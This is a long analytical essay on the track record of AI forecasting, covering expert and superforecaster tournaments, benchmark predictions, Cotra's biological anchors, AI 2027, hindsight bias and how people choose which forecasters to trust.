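AI's progress in mathematics continued to surprise people. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers answered another survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI seems to have done this in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution still awaits formal validation. If it holds, the median was about 28 years too late.

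Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's solution is correct, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't measure how well the experts predicted the timing. An expert who expected the event in 2039 and one who expected it in 2026 could both have said 60%.

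### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, which mostly cover politics and economics over the next year or so. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, set superforecasters against specialists in nuclear weapons, disease, climate and AI.

Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part in the tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which the organisers co-wrote, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Another post by the organisers, with Bridget Williams, reverses the figures. The second version must be right, because it also records that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) rounds the total to 170 and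 describes it as half superforecasters and half experts.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and forecast again.
4. The merged teams read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more.

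Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped others forecast better. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes for forecasts about that year, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

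| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Gizmodo reported that the experts had expected the olympiad gold in 2030. The superforecasters had expected it in 2035, ten years after AI achieved it.

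Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict progress on several benchmarks, and their median forecast for MATH was about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. A Google model reached 50% at the end of June 2022, while the tournament's participants were making their first forecasts. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%.

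That last figure comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus by Matthew Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The page shows the community's final forecast, 95%, beside the result. That forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until January 2025, when people could look up the leading scores. The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 would show how well people predicted the jump.

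### Why the tournament ended in a tie

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The ranking depended on the mix of questions, because the superforecasters' caution made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

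Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the average participant did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The organisers attributed this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than assuming no change but not better than extending the trend.

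Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side's arguments had moved the other much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so the early results could not show whether they were right. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

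The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Participants differed so little in skill that a strong relationship would have been hard to detect.

In a survey after the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a median 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. At least some of them contradicted themselves, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

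The samples of AI specialists were also tiny. Hadshar reports a median date of 2046 for "advanced AI" among the nine AI experts who answered, against 2060 among superforecasters. The definition required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game in about 100 hours of play. The Atari requirement is an odd one for a language model, and it could delay the date until long after AI had transformed research.

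### Forecasts for the year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results. The respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
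|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
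| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast benchmarks well, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. Part of the error came from the question, which gave $4.7 billion as the starting point when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even with the right figure, the growth of "two to three times a year" that many assumed would have led to at most $19 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of nearly five.

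The respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to conclude much from.

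Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. People who expect rapid progress on benchmarks can still disagree about whether benchmarks measure what matters, and the 2025 results could not settle that disagreement.

The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. It never edits a forecast after publication, and it publishes a reason for every grade.

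These figures are not flattering, though judging your own forecasts is risky, as Kurzweil's 86% showed. The latest year, 2025, left the most room for generous scoring, because five of its ten forecasts were scored as partial successes, as many as in the previous four years together, and only two as hits.

In an analysis of their forecasts up to 2024, the authors did best on what companies would build and sell (75%, with half credit for partial successes) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That had not happened by the deadline, so they marked it a miss, although spending later passed that level.

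A 48% hit rate means little unless we know how unlikely each event was. Anyone could reach 90% by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but getting half of a list of surprising predictions right would be remarkable. The paper acknowledges this but gives no probabilities for its forecasts, so nobody can calculate how surprising its hits were.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed successor to Moravec's argument from the brain. She wanted to know when someone would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

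She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to cases in between, based on a neural network about as large as the brain. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would be willing to spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

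GPT-3's training had used about a third of the compute in the lowest anchor, so the forecast depended on how much more developers would need. Cotra's median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The tournament's participants had answered questions about some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar reports that using the superforecasters' answers in the model gives a median of about 2080. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters was about prices, spending and algorithms rather than about the brain.

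By 2026 it was clear that the input for algorithms had been much too low. Cotra had started from a measurement of image networks, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She rounded this down to a halving every two to three years. Later estimates for language models put it at about eight months. Over five years, the difference is large:

- Halving every 30 months cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4.
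- Halving every 16 months cuts it by a factor of about 13.
- Halving every 8 months cuts it by a factor of about 180.

People who reviewed the forecast in 2026 disagreed about what this error meant. The charitable view was that Cotra had built a good model with one bad number, which she used because the study of image networks was the only measurement available in 2020. Critics suspected that she had started from the conclusion. They argued that if she had used a faster rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable again. They pointed out that her 2022 revision rested on about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms, and that it moved in the same direction as opinion around her.

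The charitable account explains more. Even the 16-month figure would have been far too slow, so Cotra's decision to round it down was a smaller error than the lack of data. The critics' theory is also hard to test, because forecasters who learn from their colleagues and forecasters who conform to them will both shift toward their colleagues' views. Neither 2040 nor 2050 has passed, so nobody can score those dates yet. Cotra's shorter-term forecasts have done well, and she came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey.

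### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story. In early 2027 of the story, a leading company builds an AI that programs better than its best engineers. The company uses it to speed up its own research and has a superintelligence by the end of the year.

"AI 2027" took its title from the mode of its forecast, the single most likely year, rather than the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next five years 10%, and spreads the remaining 30% over later dates. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. Superintelligence in 2029 would be well within this forecast, though many readers would say that "AI 2027" had been wrong.

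The pseudonymous critic titotal found errors in the calculations behind the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, says in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it paid titotal $500, and that the main correction would have delayed its median date for a superhuman programmer by about nine months. The group then built a new model.

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The report treated the scenario's year as his forecast, so the change looked larger than it was. Within about three months he had partly reversed the delay. The AI Futures Project announced that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using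 AI to write code.

Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period and reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The scenario's own writers made that estimate, which is a reason for some caution. At that pace, events the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But its events speed up sharply once AI does most of the research, and that part is still untested. The scenario also underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

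### Todd's scores

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers about 18 months. It includes his own forecasts, most of which he made after joining the panel of Murphy and colleagues in August 2025.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
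| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | 4% to 5.7% lay within his range | 5.7% |

Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that a rise from 10% to 20% would take much longer than a rise from 2% to 4%, but the two take the same time if scores grow exponentially.

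By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI researchers did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. For example, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI was not writing that much code across the software industry in September 2025, but by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

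How forecasters rank depends on the period scored. AI progress sped up between early 2025 and late 2026, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well. Forecasters with the same habit did badly on driverless cars after 2015, and Brooks's caution looked wise.

How well forecasters did also depends on the questions. Todd concentrates on benchmarks and revenue, where nearly everybody's forecasts were too low. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. On the economy as a whole, a sceptical superforecaster did as well as an enthusiast. Cautious forecasters could still do well on revenue too. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' figure of $90 billion by July, but Todd thinks his own median of $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

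Even on one benchmark, the date of the forecast matters. The AI Digest respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. More than six months later, with more evidence, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. People who follow AI closely would look very accurate in a comparison that included only the first forecast and very inaccurate in one that included only the second.

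Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics. Schmidt predicted them in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Todd picked him out after the results were in and doesn't list his other predictions for comparison.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and the five AI experts who answered put it at 9%.

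## How remembered successes decide who is trusted

Tournaments and surveys keep every answer, but most readers judge a forecaster on a few successes or failures, usually ones they remember or have read about. Forecasters often describe their own records from memory too, and psychologists have measured how people's memories of their own forecasts change once they know what happened.

### How people remember their own forecasts

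The best-known experiment concerned President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to give a probability to each of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or the superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they gave the students an unannounced second questionnaire, which asked them to write down the same probabilities again, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had happened.

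A student's memory leaned towards the outcome if the student mostly remembered their probabilities as higher than they were for events they thought had happened, and lower for the others. If the errors were random, about half the students would lean that way.

| Events and delay | Students whose memory leaned towards the outcome |
|---|---|
| All events | About 67% |
| Events they thought had happened | About 75% |
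| Events they thought had not happened | About 57% |
| Events they thought had happened, after two weeks | 67% |
| Events they thought had happened, after three months or more | 84% |

The 57% could easily be due to chance, and the gap between 67% and 84% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence gives the 84% figure in a book for intelligence analysts.

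The shifts were large for events that students had thought unlikely. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had said 20% typically remembered saying about 61% if the event seemed to have happened, and about 20% if it seemed not to have happened. Few unlikely events came true, so the 61% is a rough figure. For an event that happens, a 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and a 61% forecast has a score of 0.15, where lower is better. Forecasters who misremember in this way can therefore honestly report a much better forecast than the one they made.

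Other students had made no forecasts beforehand and only said afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the outcome about as often, so making a forecast gave the first group little protection. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) advises people to write down their predictions in advance. That helps only if they look up what they wrote. (The essay also credits Fischhoff and Beyth with a different experiment, about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, which Fischhoff ran alone.)

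Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, credit the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with starting the scientific study of hindsight bias. Later experiments found the bias in other kinds of memory. Blank et al. describe a 1977 follow-up in which people learned, for example, that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China, and then remembered being more confident of the right answer than they had been.

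Knowing an outcome has a modest average effect on people's judgements. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a shift of 0.39 standard deviations. A typical person who knows that something happened therefore gives it a higher predictability rating than about 65% of people who don't know.

Experts can misremember their own forecasts by a wide margin. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, he asked them to recall their answers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts remembered figures 31 percentage points too high on average. One who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

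These studies were about politics and general knowledge, not AI. But someone recalling today what they expected of neural networks in 2015 is looking back eleven years, far longer than the students in the Nixon study did, and knows the outcome very well.

### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

Even people with perfect memories could trust the wrong forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a mathematical model and test it with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data consisted of three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation.

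Denrell (2013) says in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters who stayed closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate overall, and that the analyst with the best results on extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. As a simplified example, suppose a quantity such as inflation varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a clue, which is the true value plus a random error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the clue's distance from the average is error, so the best forecast is only half as far from the average as the clue. A careful forecaster makes this adjustment, while a rash one takes the clue at face value. An outcome counts as extreme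 if it is more than 2 above average, which happens about once in 44 times.

| | Careful forecaster | Rash forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of extreme outcomes forecast in advance | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme forecasts that come true | 61% | 18% |

The rash forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many of the extreme outcomes. People who remember only those successes will prefer the rash forecaster, even though that forecaster's average squared error is twice as large. Fang warns that we may end up giving "forecaster of the year" awards to "a procession of cranks".

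This argument assumes that forecasters have similarly good clues and differ mainly in how strongly they react to them. If some have much better clues than others, an extreme forecast that comes true is a sign of good ability, because someone with a nearly exact clue can safely forecast what it indicates. Denrell and Fang wrote only that a success "may in fact be" a sign of poor ability, but Warwick's headline was that the experts "were just lucky".

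The newspaper data may not apply to AI. Inflation usually returns to its normal range after an unusual year, which rewards forecasters who stay near the average. AI benchmarks don't behave like that, and the conventional forecasts of 2022 to 2025 were mostly too low.

### Who gets remembered after a breakthrough

People can also pick the wrong forecasters when no forecaster can tell what is coming. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 forecasters predict every year that a great breakthrough in AI will come within twelve months, and each of the other 900 predicts it in one year out of twenty, at random. If 45 of the 900 predict it this year and the breakthrough comes, reporters will find 145 people who predicted it, of whom 100 (69%) predict it every year.

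A reporter who looked up the previous year's forecasts could exclude all 100 people who predict a breakthrough every year. About two of the other 45 would also have predicted one that year. The remaining 43 or so would have no recent false alarm, but they were guessing too. Counting misses removes people who always make the same prediction, but it does not show that the others know anything.

If a breakthrough comes once in twenty years, a forecaster who predicts it with certainty every year has an average Brier score of 0.95, where lower is better. One who gives it a 5% chance every year scores about 0.05, but won't be included in articles about the people who predicted it.

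Real cases are less clear-cut, because "this will work eventually" is a single long prediction that doesn't fail again every year. The connectionists who kept working through the 1970s were mostly making that kind of prediction. But people persisted with other approaches too. Lenat started Cyc, his hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, in 1984 and was still promoting his approach shortly before his death in 2023. Few people cite his persistence as evidence of foresight, though it took as much conviction as Hinton's.

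### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, thought many readers had accepted this conclusion because of who wrote it. That June he replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, arguing that Yudkowsky's estimates should count for no more than those of other smart people who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

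As evidence, Garfinkel listed six examples that he called "cherry-picked". They included the failed forecasts about nanotechnology and about the institute's own AI. He also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a small team secretly building a self-improving AI, "a brain in a box in a basement", with very little computing power. He wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad, but fair when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to their own successes.

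After the post had drawn many comments, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. Some years earlier he had read old essays and mailing lists and got the impression that each stage of Yudkowsky's career rested on a dramatic belief that later looked wrong or overconfident. He wrote down the examples that came to mind first, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. He said a second version should either defend the claim about deference properly or drop it. He still thought the record showed a strong bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One reader pointed out that the two clearest failures came from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career.

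Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to judging people by counting their errors. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people without embarrassing misses had mostly made no large claims, so counting errors rewards those who say little. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. He would correct for that but still give the resulting view a lot of weight, because he thought newcomers most need a pioneer to show them which ideas to take seriously.

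Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that people who have to make decisions also need the numbers. If AI is going to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would do the same makes no difference. Someone who puts the chance of that at 99.99% will think such work matters in one case out of 10,000, while someone who says 50% will think it matters in one case out of two. This changes the value of the work 5,000-fold. (Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand and said so. Even a debate about whom to trust relied on a retelling.)

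Ngo replied that readers should not borrow one number from a thinker without the rest of that thinker's outlook. He preferred to divide resources between several outlooks and use each share as that outlook recommends. Shah thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares, and that cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the resources.

Ngo has the better argument about whom to read, but Garfinkel and Shah have the better argument about how much to believe what one reads. Garfinkel separated the two questions and agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker. By 2022 the people in this debate already took the danger seriously, so they mainly disagreed about its probability, and being first with an idea is weak evidence about that.

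In a side discussion, readers debated whether someone can be right and still overconfident. In 2008 Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, an obvious fact. A physicist who shared this view argued that if it is true, the most confident people deserve the most credit. Another reader answered that even if it is true, the evidence might justify no more than 99.9% confidence. The second reader was right, because someone who is certain that a fair coin will land heads is overconfident even if it does.

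In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he had come out of the debate with Hanson better than Hanson had, and he credited Amodei with foreseeing GPT-2 and GPT-3. A critic replied that a track record should consist of many forecasts with probabilities. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger then complained that the same critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list, which had no probabilities either. The complaint is fair, because a standard that excludes informal successes must also exclude informal failures. Yudkowsky has also admitted misses, including a lost bet that AlphaGo would improve more slowly than it did.

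### Old successes as credentials

News reports often introduce forecasters by what they got right. In May 2023 Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Metz added that Hinton had taken up neural networks as a student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. That choice is good evidence of his judgement about a research method, but much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

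In the same article, Hinton said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. His warning came partly from that mistake about the pace. Readers who trust the warning because he was right about neural networks are judging it by his record instead of his argument, and so are readers who reject it because he was wrong about radiologists.

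Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, before ChatGPT. When AI 2027 came out, Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, told readers of his newsletter that Kokotajlo had got everything in the earlier story right, and then listed exceptions. US limits on chip exports and strong AI play at the board game Diplomacy had both come in 2022, much earlier than in the story. A predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened.

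Alexander included the exceptions, so readers could judge Kokotajlo's record for themselves. That record is a good reason to take seriously his expectations for the next few years of ordinary progress. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, because nothing in the earlier story tested that.

### Dismissing forecasters by their failures

The many failed forecasts of advanced AI don't show that such forecasts are worthless, though some people draw that lesson. We should expect an unbroken run of failures right up to the event, and also if the event never comes. Suppose that from 1960 onwards someone predicts every year that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and that it arrives in 2030. By the end of 2029, sixty of these forecasts have passed their deadlines, and all sixty have failed. The ten forecasts made from 2020 to 2029 then come true.

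Failed predictions still count against the people who made them, and against methods that keep putting the event the same number of years away. Simon's missed 1985 deadline is some evidence that he was too optimistic, but it gives little reason to doubt a forecast that someone else makes in 2026 from different evidence.

Websites that collect failed forecasts make it easier to misjudge a forecaster's record. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) exists in at least two versions, one with 23 predictions and one with 29. The compilers accepted only predictions that had failed and listed one per person, so someone with 40 successes and one miss looks the same as someone who was wrong 41 times.

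The deadline requirement also means that most entries on Keenable's list are too optimistic, because a person who says that machines will *never* do something sets no date to miss. One version includes Dreyfus as an example of the opposite error. The other includes Legg, though it notes that he gave a most likely year and promised nothing. His prediction isn't a failure, because a most likely year is not a deadline.

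AI Forecast Ledger (2026) records successes as well as failures, but it selects "the loudest public predictions". By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. Loud predictions are usually the extreme ones, so a low success rate among them doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. The grading can also test a different claim from the one quoted. The entry for Hinton quotes his prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists, but the test is whether the number of radiologists fell.

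AI Prophecy Index (2025) takes a better approach by following three people, Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, and recording 56 of their predictions. But its hit rate counts only predictions that are already settled, which favours forecasters whose deadlines haven't passed. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030. Suppose someone makes ten such predictions and five will eventually come true, two of them by 2026. The hit rate in 2026 is two out of two, or 100%, and falls to 50% by 2030.

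The AI-assisted scoring is also generous in places. Aschenbrenner predicted that large technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. AI Prophecy Index marks this as confirmed mainly by counting the companies' entire cloud businesses, which total more than $270 billion, though much of that is ordinary storage and computing. It also states that the AI gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad required solving all six problems, but Google DeepMind's system won gold by solving five.

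### What a complete record can show

A good forecasting record is some evidence of skill. In the tournaments that Tetlock helped run for the US intelligence agencies, superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in a year. Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year. If their results had been pure luck, only about 2% would have.

It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. Someone who guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, so about 170 of every 1,000 guessers will look skilled. The chance of guessing at least 70 out of 100 correctly is about one in 25,000. Most public predictions about AI come from people who have made only one or two, and the few predictions that are remembered are not a random sample.

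The tournament questions also had answers within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their errors. A good record on such questions is weaker evidence of skill at predicting events decades away. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about human extinction.

A forecasting record is most useful if the forecaster published every prediction in advance, with dates, and left the failures in place. Brooks's predictions and those in the State of AI Report meet this standard, though in both cases the forecasters grade themselves. Publishing this way gives critics a list of errors to quote. If only the forecasters who do it are penalized for their misses, careful forecasters will learn to be vague.

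Concrete predictions deserve some credit even when they are wrong, because they give other people something to test, but this should not be counted as credit for accuracy. Nobody can correct a prediction that AI will "transform everything in time". Moravec's 1976 forecast failed, but because he showed each step, readers could see that he had expected the price of computing to fall faster than it did. Critics of Cotra's model could likewise trace its late dates largely to one number, the rate at which algorithms improve.

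### Checking a claimed success

A reader who hears that somebody predicted an event can find the original statement, count that person's misses, compare the prediction with what others said at the time, and check whether the reason given for it was right. A good example is the one hit in AI Forecast Ledger, which credits Yudkowsky with predicting, in a bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025.

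In November 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano settled on about 8%. Going by these figures, neither expected it to happen.

Any count of Yudkowsky's predictions should include his earlier failed predictions about nanotechnology and his own institute's AI, as well as his lost bet on AlphaGo, where he expected progress to be slower than it was. He has stated few of his views as probabilities, so nobody can compute an average score for him.

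**What others said.** The participants in the 2022 tournament answered a very similar question some months later.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All four scores are poor, but Yudkowsky was the closest. He also had less information than the tournament's participants, who answered after AI had begun to improve quickly at competition mathematics.

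Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in AI abilities, while Christiano expected smoother trends. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system came within one point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the gold in 2025 was a small further improvement. Progress was faster than Christiano had guessed, but its last stage fit his view better than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky had given the result a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a reader who had trusted them equally on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If the gold had come in 2026 instead, the reader should, by the same calculation, have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84.
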